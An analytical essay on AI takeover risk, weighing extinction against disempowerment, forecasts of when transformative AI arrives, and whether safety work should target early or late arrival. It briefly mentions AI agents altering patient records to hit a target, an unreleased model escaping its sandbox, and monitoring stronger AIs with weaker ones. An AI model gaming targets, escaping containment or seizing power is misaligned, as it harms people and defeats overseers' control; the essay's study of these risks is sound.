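The risk of extinction from a takeover is the risk of takeover multiplied by the chance that a takeover leads to extinction. If that chance is Greenblatt's 25%, Christiano's 15% risk of takeover over three years would mean about a 4% risk of extinction. With Levin's figures it would mean about 12%, if 29 of his 37 percentage points are for extinction or something close to it.

The same calculation also works backwards, from the chance of extinction to the chance of takeover. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). If takeover were the only way AI could cause extinction, someone who agreed with both Hubinger and Greenblatt would have to think a takeover was more than 40% likely. With Levin's figures in place of Greenblatt's,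 they would have to think it was more than about 13% likely.

### Whether extinction and disempowerment should be kept apart

Greenblatt doesn't think these disagreements should change what most people do. If a takeover would be terrible in any case, the reasons to prevent it are about as strong whether it would kill 25% of people or 90%. Survivors would still have lost control of their future, and he expects the AIs to make much worse use of the rest of the universe than people would. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) likewise treats a takeover as a catastrophe if it kills people, or if it permanently deprives them of control over their future or of the ability to lead flourishing lives.

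Soares agrees for a similar reason. He mostly wants the future of the whole universe to be wonderful, so it matters relatively little to him whether people end up dead, in an alien zoo or on a spare asteroid. Christiano says the risk of billions of deaths would be unacceptable at 10%, 50% or 90%, and that he also cares a lot about whether humanity builds a flourishing civilisation.

Shulman objects that most people care much more about whether they, their families and their society will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. If someone whose real concern is the galaxies tells them that AI will almost certainly kill everyone, they may support a cause they would otherwise have cared about less. He compares this to a climate activist falsely saying that missing an emissions target will soon kill everyone. Soares denies misleading anyone, because he would count every plausible future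 after a takeover as death. He also suspects that people who say they care mainly about their own lives and their families would change their minds if they thought about it.

Shulman is right that people who warn of death should mean that people will die. People clearly respond to such warnings. Axios reports that a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, had more than 110 million views within days. The debate grew when Hubinger wrote that AI "could kill all humans". Readers would not take that to include a future in which everyone lives comfortably but has no power. In the December polls, about 80% of the 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom.

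The distinction also matters for whether to build AGI. One respondent to *Quick polls on AGI doom* gave a 15% chance to mass death and a 60% chance to disempowerment without it, so that person's estimate of doom is either 15% or 75%, depending on whether doom includes disempowerment. Another answer accepted building AGI at up to an 80% chance of doom, partly because a powerful AI might quickly help even disempowered people with poverty and ageing. Someone who considers disempowerment nearly as bad as extinction could agree with all these forecasts and still decide against building AGI.

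## Whether a distant arrival date makes the risk less important

A superintelligence could be worth worrying about even if it is decades away, because nobody knows how long it will take to learn to build one safely. If people keep improving their machines, they will eventually build one, and fifty years would not be enough time to prepare if the preparation took a hundred. In his 2016 talk, Harris said that when AI researchers wanted to be reassuring, they most often said such machines were probably 50 or 100 years away. He called it a "total non sequitur" to conclude from this that the risk isn't worth worrying about.

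Harris borrowed an example from the computer scientist Russell, in which an alien civilisation sends a message saying that it will reach Earth in 50 years and telling people to get ready. Harris thought people would feel more urgency about the aliens than they feel about AI. In answers that Tegmark reproduced, Hawking warned against trusting anyone who claimed to know whether human-level AI would come within a lifetime. Because the safety research might take decades, he wanted it to start immediately "rather than the night before the first strong AI is switched on".

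The analogy of a message from aliens who will arrive in 50 years is a good reply to anyone who would ignore a danger just because it is that far away. But unlike the aliens' arrival, which has a known date that nobody on Earth can change, AI's arrival has no known date, and people can postpone it because they are the ones building it. People also couldn't tell from the message what the aliens are like, so they might spend the first twenty years preparing for the wrong thing. The best critics of early work on AI safety have made a similar argument.

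### The case for leaving the problem until later

Harris quoted an unnamed researcher who had compared worrying about AI safety to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison comes from Andrew Ng, who was then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu. There is a sensible idea behind it. Nobody has landed on Mars yet, and the first settlers would have to solve many other problems before crowding became one of them. They would also have plenty of warning. A population of 100 settlers growing by 2% a year would take about 800 years to reach a billion. People living there in the meantime would understand the problem far better than anyone on Earth does now.

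The comparison therefore depends on how much warning people would get. Crowding develops slowly and visibly, and people can still respond once a planet is slightly too crowded. An AI takeover might be permanent, and if AI speeds up AI research, it could come soon after the first clear signs of danger.

A stronger objection is that people can't do much useful work on a technology that doesn't exist yet. In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay from Forethought, Ord cites the policy researcher Helen Toner, who recalls that people who thought advanced AI was far away used to call any work on controlling it premature. They had a point, because anyone who had worked out detailed safety measures for the AI systems of 2016 would have had to throw much of that work away. Ord notes that nine years before he wrote, there were no large language models and no transformers, the design most of these models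 use. Later researchers also have better tools and more colleagues, so a year of their work may achieve more.

But some kinds of preparation are slow and don't depend much on the details of the technology. Training researchers and negotiating treaties both take years. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, he did not know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", the field Dafoe was trying to start. It now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments want to hire them. This is only one example, and a successful one, but it shows that a field of experts needed in 2026 may have to be started in 2016.

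Critics also point out that AI is already harming people, and that money and attention spent on a distant danger can't be spent on helping them. This is a good reason to compare what each kind of work would achieve, and in many cases work on present harms might well achieve more. But the date alone doesn't settle the comparison, because the distant danger could be far larger. The two kinds of work also overlap. Developers who stop today's AI agents from altering patients' records to hit a target help current patients and learn something about controlling more powerful systems.

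The last objection is that economists would discount a distant catastrophe, just as they discount distant gains. At a discount rate $r$, the weight on something that happens in $T$ years is

$$\frac{1}{(1+r)^T}$$

At a discount rate of 3% a year, a death 50 years from now counts about 0.23 times as much as a death today, and a death 100 years from now about 0.05 times as much. The death of all eight billion people in 50 years would therefore count as much as 1.8 billion deaths today. So even if one accepts the discount, a distant catastrophe is still important, though less so than an immediate one.

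This discount also probably should not apply to deaths. Economists discount money mainly because it can earn interest and because people in the future will probably be richer, and neither reason makes a death in 2076 less bad than a death this year. People who care mostly about themselves and their families, as Shulman thinks most people do, have a better reason to give a distant takeover less weight. Someone who is 40 now would be 90 in 50 years, so they would lose far fewer years of life to a takeover then than to one next year. A distant date does make the risk less important to such people, and Harris was wrong to call the date completely irrelevant.

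### The race between preparation and arrival

Both sides would probably agree that the most important question is whether people will be ready when the AI arrives. Both the date it will arrive and the date people will be ready are uncertain.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that superintelligence arrives in 5 years, a 40% chance that it arrives in 15 and a 40% chance that it arrives in 50. Suppose also that learning to build it safely takes either 10 years or 30 years, with equal probability, however soon the AI arrives. If people start now, they will be unready if the AI arrives in 5 years, or if it arrives in 15 and the preparation takes 30. The chance of being unready is therefore

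$$0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 40\%$$

If they wait ten years before starting, they will finish in 20 or 40 years. They will be unready if the AI arrives in 5 or 15 years, which has a 60% chance of happening. The table also includes two longer waits.

| Preparation starts | AI arrives in 5 years | AI arrives in 15 years | AI arrives in 50 years | Chance of being unready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | Unready | Ready if it takes 10 years | Ready | 40% |
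| In 10 years | Unready | Unready | Ready | 60% |
| In 25 years | Unready | Unready | Ready if it takes 10 years | 80% |
| In 45 years | Unready | Unready | Unready | 100% |

If preparation takes 10 years and the AI arrives in 15, the preparation will be finished in time if it starts now, but not if it starts in ten years. The choice makes no such difference if the AI arrives in 5 years, which is too soon for this kind of preparation, or in 50, which leaves enough time either way. The reason to start now therefore depends on the 15-year case, and discounting over 50 years hardly affects it. At a 3% annual discount rate, harm 15 years away still has 64% of the weight of harm today.

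If everyone knew that the AI would arrive in exactly 50 years, they could wait 20 years and still be sure of finishing their preparations in time. So a distant arrival date does affect what people should do now. But people who had 50 years and did nothing for the first 45 would be no better prepared than people who had only 5.

Likewise, slowing AI down lowers the risk only if people use the extra time to prepare. If a slowdown moved all three arrival dates back by ten years and people started preparing now, their chance of being unready would fall from 40% to 30%. If they put off preparing for ten years because of the slowdown, it would stay at 40%.

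In the example, preparation is all or nothing, but half-finished work would presumably help. Being unprepared also doesn't guarantee disaster, since the AI might care about people anyway.

### When waiting would be right

Waiting can make sense if it makes the preparation much faster. Suppose people would understand AI so much better in ten years that the preparation would then take 5 or 15 years instead of 10 or 30. Waiting ten years would leave them with a 40% chance of being unready, the same as starting now, and would save ten years of effort. If the preparation would then take only 5 years in either case, waiting would lower that chance to 20%, and starting now would be a mistake.

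This is the strongest version of the argument that early work is premature, but it holds only if the improvement is large. Ordinary AI research will provide some of that improvement by showing what the systems are like, but some probably has to come from people who started on the safety problems early and found out which approaches fail.

Waiting can also be right if the early work is too expensive. Let $K$ be what people save by waiting, $\Delta p$ the increase in the chance of being unready, and $H$ the harm they should expect from being unready. If $K$ and $H$ are in the same units, waiting is better when

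$$K > \Delta p \times H$$

Suppose being unready adds one percentage point to the chance that everyone dies, or 80 million expected deaths. Waiting ten years adds 20 percentage points to the chance of being unready, so it adds 16 million expected deaths, or about 10 million after discounting at 3% for 15 years. If the early work cost $1 billion a year for ten years, starting now would cost about $1,000 for each death avoided. American regulators commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million. These inputs are invented, but they would have to overstate the deaths avoided per dollar by a factor of about 10,000 for waiting to look better by that standard.

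Finally, people could safely wait if they were sure to get enough warning. In the example, that would mean seeing the AI coming 30 years ahead. Ord thinks the uncertainty is very unlikely to clear up until the changes are already happening, when only hasty responses will be possible. He compares a government that picks whichever credible date it likes best with a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. (How people should divide their effort between early and late arrival is a separate problem.)

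### What the forecasts are about

Forecasters' dates are hard to compare because the forecasters are predicting different events. Ord forecasts transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, and he gives an 80% chance that it will arrive between 3 and 100 years from now.

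Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped create the *AI 2027* scenario, is known for expecting AI soon. Ord cites his forecast of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would happen by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. By American presidential term, the probabilities were 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later.

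Other forecasts in Ord's essay differ in subject as well as date. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's median is 2032 for AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, gives 2045 for the full automation of remote work. All three could be right, because an AI could be very clever but slow to learn a particular job, and companies could take years to replace their remote staff with it.

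Ord thinks these terms are useful even though they are vague. He compares general AI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers can see from a distance that they will walk into it, but once the mist thickens, they can't agree on whether they are inside. A piece in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that the best current AI already counts as artificial general intelligence. Ord sets the bar higher but agrees that the question is debatable. For planning, he prefers to use the point at which AI starts to change civilisation, because most plans need to produce results before then.

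### How the dates have moved

When Harris gave his talk, many people expected advanced AI to be a long way off. According to Toner, before ChatGPT came out in 2022, "short" timelines meant 10 to 20 years, while "long" timelines meant no sign of such AI arriving within 30 years, and perhaps not this century. Many people who defend long timelines now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years, which used to count as short.

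Two large surveys of AI researchers show part of this change. In 2022 and again in 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked presenters at the main academic conferences when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The expected wait shortened by about 30% in one year. Individual answers varied widely, and the 80% ranges of the combined forecasts stretched from years to centuries. These surveys are now mainly of historical interest because they predate most of the progress that has since changed forecasters' minds.

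In October 2026, the median forecast on the forecasting website Metaculus was that the first general AI system would be announced in November 2030. About 1,900 people had made predictions, and the middle half of the forecast ran from March 2028 to October 2036. To qualify, a system must meet demanding conditions, including physical skills such as assembling a complicated model car. For a "weakly general" system, which needs no such skills, the median was September 2027.

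In February 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030, and the middle half of forecasts ran from late 2026 to 2038. Over about 20 months, the median moved only seven months later, to November 2030, and the range narrowed by around three years. Metaculus forecasters also gave a median of 28 months between a weakly general AI and a superintelligent one. Counting from September 2027, that puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for the more demanding kind of general AI. Different people answered each question, and medians don't have to add up, but the mismatch is a good reason not to read much into the exact month.

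### The new evidence from inside Anthropic

The October Metaculus figures came before the most important recent evidence, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining performance data for released and unreleased models, records of computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewing roughly 15 people.

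Researchers estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. The researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and they tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI.

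This matters for timelines because most forecasts assumed a slower pace. If transformative AI needed another 12 years of progress at the old rate, it would take 6 years at double that rate, and less if the pace kept rising. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR also found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

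The estimate is uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the analysts treat the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include models from other companies. Twelve years of progress would take about 11 years at 1.1 times the old pace, 4 years at 2.9 times and 8.6 years at 1.4 times. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but it says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's reading of much of the evidence, although METR has no obvious reason to exaggerate.

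The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, changed its forecast within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028, which replaces Kokotajlo's earlier estimate of 27% by 2028.

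The forecasters calculate that if METR is right, AI has sped up progress to about 1.7 times its earlier rate. Less than three months earlier, even the fastest version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. They then extended several trends to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gave the second half of 2027, and using employees' reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. Among the runs of their main model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median was February 2027. The median was later when they also required the runs to match a smaller speed-up in May.

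The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several rely on measurements from Anthropic. If those measurements exaggerate the speed-up, most of the dates are too early. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors, though they think these are very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

| Forecast | Event | Central estimate | Spread |
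|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, March 2026 | AI that could take over if misaligned and doubles the rate of progress | 2038 | 80% range of 3 to 100 years |
| Kokotajlo, as of March 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 80% range of 2027 to after 2050 |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | First general AI system | November 2030 | Middle half from March 2028 to October 2036 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that could replace human AI researchers | 2027 | Assumes no deliberate slowdown |

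These forecasts can replace the invented dates in the race between preparation and arrival. On Ord's forecast, preparation that started in March 2026 and took 12 years would have an even chance of finishing in time. On Kokotajlo's earlier forecast, preparation would have had to take about 4 years to have the same chance. On the November forecast, preparation that takes until the start of 2028 has between a 35% and a 65% chance of being too late for AI that outperforms top experts. Anyone who takes these forecasts seriously cannot assume there is time to delay preparation.

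### How good the forecasters have been

Recent errors in forecasting AI have mostly been underestimates of progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and someone who assumed that whatever they promised in 6 months would take 6 to 18 would have done fairly well. Todd says his own forecasts were also too cautious.

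Cotra (2026) gives an example in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January 2026, the best model that METR had measured could complete about half of software tasks that take a human engineer around five hours. Cotra predicted that this task length would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months of the prediction, METR had measured a new model at about 12 hours, and Cotra thought the forecast already looked much too low. The new measurement was very imprecise (plausibly 5 to 66 hours) because even the hardest tasks in the test were becoming too easy.

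But forecasters have also overestimated the pace of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on measurable targets had reached only about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) had already put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did. An important reason was the new model's lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point. METR's findings now call that lower estimate into question.

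The group then shortened its timelines again. By April, Kokotajlo's median date for when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The dates barely changed in August, though Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that they felt somewhat more confident. The large revision came three months later. When specialists move their dates by years in both directions within twelve months, a wide range like Ord's seems wiser than confidence in any single year. Still, the newest evidence is a good reason to put more probability on the next few years than Ord did in March.

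### Why the effects may come later than the abilities

AI may also be able to do something long before it changes how people live. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. In their example, AI may well find promising drugs much faster, but each drug still has to go through clinical trials, which take years. They see this as a reason to work on faster trials, and do not think it settles the matter. In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet, which they count as normal technologies despite their enormous effects.

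Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that success on tests carries over to research. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks a computer can check and open-ended tasks that someone has to judge. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected them. This is a fair challenge to forecasts based on METR's estimate, which is mostly about well-defined tasks. If choosing what to investigate remains difficult for AI, progress could slow once AI has taken over the parts of research that are easy to check. But an AI that can't write a good paper alone can still help Anthropic's researchers work faster, so the rejected papers are better evidence against full automation in 2027 than against the speed-up METR has already measured.

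Slow adoption is more reassuring about some dangers than others. If companies and governments take decades to hand work over to AI, people will have more time to prevent the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A misaligned AI trying to seize power would not wait for regulatory approval, although it might still have to wait until there were enough robots and factories for it to operate without people.

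A long delay between an AI's abilities and their effects also makes it harder to tell how close the danger is. Ord's definition of transformative AI includes the ability to take over, and an AI might gain that ability while most offices and hospitals still worked much as they do today. People who waited for mass unemployment or many new medicines before preparing could find that the most dangerous systems already existed.

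## How to weigh early arrival against late arrival

Asking how much attention an early arrival of superintelligence deserves can mean asking how likely it is to end badly, or whether work done now could do much to prevent that. An early arrival could be the most dangerous kind and still be a poor target for effort, if nothing people did in the time available would make much difference.

### How the risk changes with the date

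Let $p(t)$ be the chance that superintelligence arrives at date $t$, and $r(t)$ the chance that it then disregards human interests with catastrophic results. The total risk is

$$R = \sum_t p(t) \times r(t)$$

Suppose again that a far more capable AI has a 20% chance of arriving in 5 years, a 40% chance of arriving in 15 and a 40% chance of arriving in 50, and that the danger is lower the later it arrives.

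| Arrival | Chance of arrival | Risk if it arrives then | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 5 years | 20% | 30% | 6 points |
| In 15 years | 40% | 20% | 8 points |
| In 50 years | 40% | 10% | 4 points |
| Total | 100% | | 18% |

The earliest date has a fifth of the probability but a third of the risk. If new evidence moved 20 percentage points of probability from the last date to the first, the total risk would rise only from 18% to 22%, but the first date would account for more than half of it. So evidence such as METR's findings about Anthropic may do more to change which years people should worry about than how much they should worry. That would not hold if the risk fell more steeply with later dates. With risks of 60%, 20% and 2% for the three dates, the same evidence would raise the total from 21% to 32%.

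There are good reasons to expect the risk to be lower if advanced AI arrives later. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor compare worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They think an AI takeover is probably less likely on the later dates. Safety researchers would have had 8 or 18 more years to learn, and governments would have had longer to notice the problem. AI would probably also improve more slowly after reaching human level, because a late arrival suggests that each improvement is hard to make. Slower progress helps because the best available methods for controlling a strong AI use weaker, trusted AIs to watch it, and these methods work less well when the strong AI is far ahead.

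The counterargument MacAskill and Taylor find most convincing is that today's AI may be an unusually safe kind because it learns from human writing. A later design might instead learn from scratch by winning strategy games, and people would then lose one of their main advantages over ants.

Time could also bring more competitors. In his Forethought essay on broad timelines, Ord points out that by 2035 China would have had 13 years to build its own chip industry in response to American export controls. Cheaper computing power would let more groups build dangerous systems. People who had warned about AI might have lost influence after years without the changes they described. Public opinion is harder to predict, but Ord thinks unemployment could be above 10% by then, which might make much stricter laws possible.

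On balance the risk probably does fall, but mostly because people would use the time to prepare.

Forecasts of the risk for particular dates are rare, and MacAskill and Taylor don't give one for takeover. Taylor does estimate the related risk that a handful of people use AI to seize power. If the United States dominates, she puts the chance of a coup there at about 22% for arrival in 2027, 10% for 2035 and 7% for 2045. But she thinks China is more likely to dominate on later dates, and she puts the chance of extreme concentration of power in that case at about 50%. Her overall estimate of the chance of avoiding such an outcome therefore hardly changes, at 76%, 80% and 75% for the three dates. These are all guesses, but they illustrate how the risk can fall in one country without falling for the world, because the country in the lead may change.

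### How leverage changes the weights

Leverage, written $L(t)$, is how much a given effort reduces the risk if AI arrives at date $t$. Someone deciding what to work on should weight each date by

$$p(t) \times L(t)$$

Suppose effort does three times as much good if AI arrives in 5 years as if it arrives in 15, and a third as much if it arrives in 50. Multiplying the forecast probabilities of 20%, 40% and 40% by 3, 1 and 1/3, then scaling the results to add up to 100%, gives weights of about 53%, 35% and 12%. The earliest date now gets more than half the weight, although its probability is still 20%.

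*Timelines to what?*, a 2026 post on the blog Multiplier, applies the same multipliers to a more realistic spread of dates. It starts from Greenblatt's rough view of when people will make the most important decisions about AI, which he expects somewhat later than the automation of AI research.

| Period | Share of important decisions | Multiplier | Share after multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
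| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033 to 2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

In the author's example, someone could spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy that would make them 40% more effective from then until 2036. Before multiplying, the degree is slightly better, because they would give up the 15% of decisions that come before 2029 and gain 40% of the next 45%, or 18%. After multiplying, they would give up 44% to gain about 17%, so they should go straight to work.

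The multipliers are the weakest part of this. The author took them from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey by the funder Coefficient Giving, and says they could well be totally wrong. With milder multipliers of 1.5, 1 and 2/3, the share before 2029 would be 24% instead of 44%, and going straight to work would be only narrowly better than the degree. The survey is also old, and early arrival has become less neglected since the funder's staff answered it. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes an open letter asking the American government to support ways of slowing automated AI development, which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed by the summer of 2026.

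### Whether early arrival really offers more leverage

The usual argument for giving early arrival extra weight is that the world would be least prepared and few people would have worked on the problem, so each additional researcher would be a larger share of everyone who ever works on it. The Multiplier post adds that people could then also aim their work more precisely, because they already know which companies, techniques and political leaders are likely to matter.

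On numbers alone, early arrival has an advantage only to the extent that other people's effort grows faster than one's own. A field that grows by 20% a year is about six times larger after ten years, so a newcomer then would add about a sixth as much relative to its size. But MacAskill and Taylor point out that people who start now can grow their own resources too, by investing money or training other researchers. Someone whose students and savings multiplied sixfold would still account for the same share of the field. Other people's effort seems likely to grow faster than one's own once governments take the danger seriously, but the advantage of starting early is still smaller than the growth of the field suggests.

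How much effort achieves also depends on how bad the odds are. One simple model supposes that risk falls along an S-shaped curve as preparation $x$ increases:

$$r = \frac{1}{1 + e^{x}}$$

A little more preparation then lowers the risk in proportion to $r(1-r)$, which is largest when the risk is 50% and tiny when disaster is nearly certain or nearly impossible. If the risks for early, middle and late arrival are 30%, 20% and 10%, the values are 0.21, 0.16 and 0.09, so extra preparation lowers the risk about 1.3 times as much for early arrival as for the middle date. If a pessimist puts the risks at 95%, 80% and 50%, the values are about 0.05, 0.16 and 0.25, and extra preparation helps most for late arrival. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* makes both points without the numbers: people who think disaster unlikely should concentrate on unusually early arrival, where most of the danger lies,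 while people who think it very likely should concentrate on the later worlds that still have a chance. This could explain why people who agree about the dates disagree about what to do.

MacAskill and Taylor argue that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows would be good, a factor most discussions leave out. They each multiply the probabilities they assign to avoiding a dictatorship, avoiding other catastrophes, giving power to people with good enough values, and avoiding later mistakes about values. Taylor gets 0.21 for arrival in 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045, although her figures for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16. MacAskill's estimates are much lower, at 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043, but he also ranks 2035 highest. By their figures, work aimed at 2027 has to reduce the risk of takeover by 30% to 50% more than work aimed at 2035 to be equally valuable.

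They think researchers and policy experts who can start immediately probably meet that condition. Funders probably don't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two, whereas a slower transition might let them hire huge numbers of AI researchers. For work on improving the future after people have avoided a takeover, they tentatively favour planning for 2045.

This is a good reason not to assume that early arrival must offer more leverage, but it doesn't show that late arrival offers more. MacAskill and Taylor admit that on another day their estimates could easily have put 2027 first. Their extra factor also matters much less to people who mainly want themselves and their families to survive. For them, only the reduction in risk counts, and MacAskill and Taylor think experts who can start now could reduce it most if AI arrives early.

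The evidence has also changed since they wrote in January. In response to METR's findings, *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) suggests a median of early 2028 for superintelligence if nobody slows development. It argues that in many scenarios where the leading company fails to align its AI, people can avoid catastrophe only by pausing or sharply slowing development within 6 to 12 months, and that most non-technical safety work won't pay off in that time. It instead suggests persuading AI companies to slow down, lobbying California for a law or an executive order, and being ready to lobby Congress or the president after a serious incident.

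That follows if the dates are right. But a successful campaign for a pause would delay AI, and people would then need the treaties, trained researchers and new institutions that take years to build. If everyone had dropped that work to campaign, they would waste part of the time they had gained.

### Hedging across the range

Ord recommends hedging against early arrival. He would give it somewhat more effort than its probability alone justifies, because people are least prepared for it, while still planning for later dates. In the Forethought essay, he says governments and universities do far too little of this. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk may have gone too far, betting on early arrival instead of hedging against it.

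Ord lists projects that take years to produce results, such as founding an organisation, doing basic research, completing a PhD, writing a book, training students and rising through a government department. In 2009 he and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to charity. It now has more than 10,000 members, and Ord thinks it has had thousands of times the effect he would have had through his own donations alone.

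A book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. Ord sees about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives before then, which would leave the book with 80% of its expected value. The book would still be the better choice if it was at least 1.25 times as valuable as the best quick project. Someone persuaded by the November forecasts might put the chance at 60%, which would raise the required ratio to 2.5. Ord says it isn't unusual for someone's best option to be several times better than the next, so some slow projects would still be worth choosing, but many that looked sensible in March would not.

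Delaney argues that work for early arrival carries over to later dates better than the reverse. Safety researchers who prepare for 2028 will still have their skills, colleagues and results if AI arrives later, but those who prepare for 2045 can't recover the lost years if it arrives in 2028. Delaney notes an exception for work that has to happen in sequence. For example, a movement that doubles every three years can't make up for ten lost years with a burst of effort at the end. Some work for early arrival also carries over badly. Plans built around the present government and leading companies may be useless in 2035, and loud predictions of disaster by 2028 could make people less willing to listen later.

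Delaney suggests planning for the 30th percentile of one's forecast, the date by which one sees a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. The Multiplier weights favour even earlier dates, with half their weight falling before about the start of 2030, the 22nd percentile of Greenblatt's original forecast. But a single planning date makes more sense for one person than for everyone together. Delaney thinks people inside AI companies should concentrate on very early arrival and school pupils on later arrival, even if they all agree on the forecast. That seems right, because a company's safety team can do far more by 2028 than a pupil can.

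### What companies gain by slowing down

The people building AI partly choose the arrival date, which the discussion so far has treated as something to predict. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The following month, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower improvement across the industry so that work on the risks could keep up, adding that "we must make wise use of the time we gain".

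In November, Amodei (2026) rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He thinks careful choices can make the risks very small. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He says the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, and that no incident prompted the decision (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

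The AI Futures Project calculated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), who reports the result in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. The delay is short because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. If the risk falls by one percentage point a year, as it does between the first two dates in the example, three extra days lower it by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

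The arrival date is a poor measure of the delay's benefits. Anthropic also gets six weeks to improve its security before it has a more capable model that others could steal. It is harder to judge whether the company gave anything up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. The outside evaluators now working inside the company are better placed to find out than readers of the announcement.

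Anthropic's other measure may postpone superintelligence by more. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect on superintelligence, while Lifland estimated the effect on two earlier milestones.

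| Waiting period | Superhuman AI researcher | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | About 2 months later (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months later (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days later |

The estimates all come from the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. They depend on the waiting period applying throughout the acceleration. The delays are short because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped to gain "even an extra year or two", while the estimated delay from a 60-day wait is about a third of a year.

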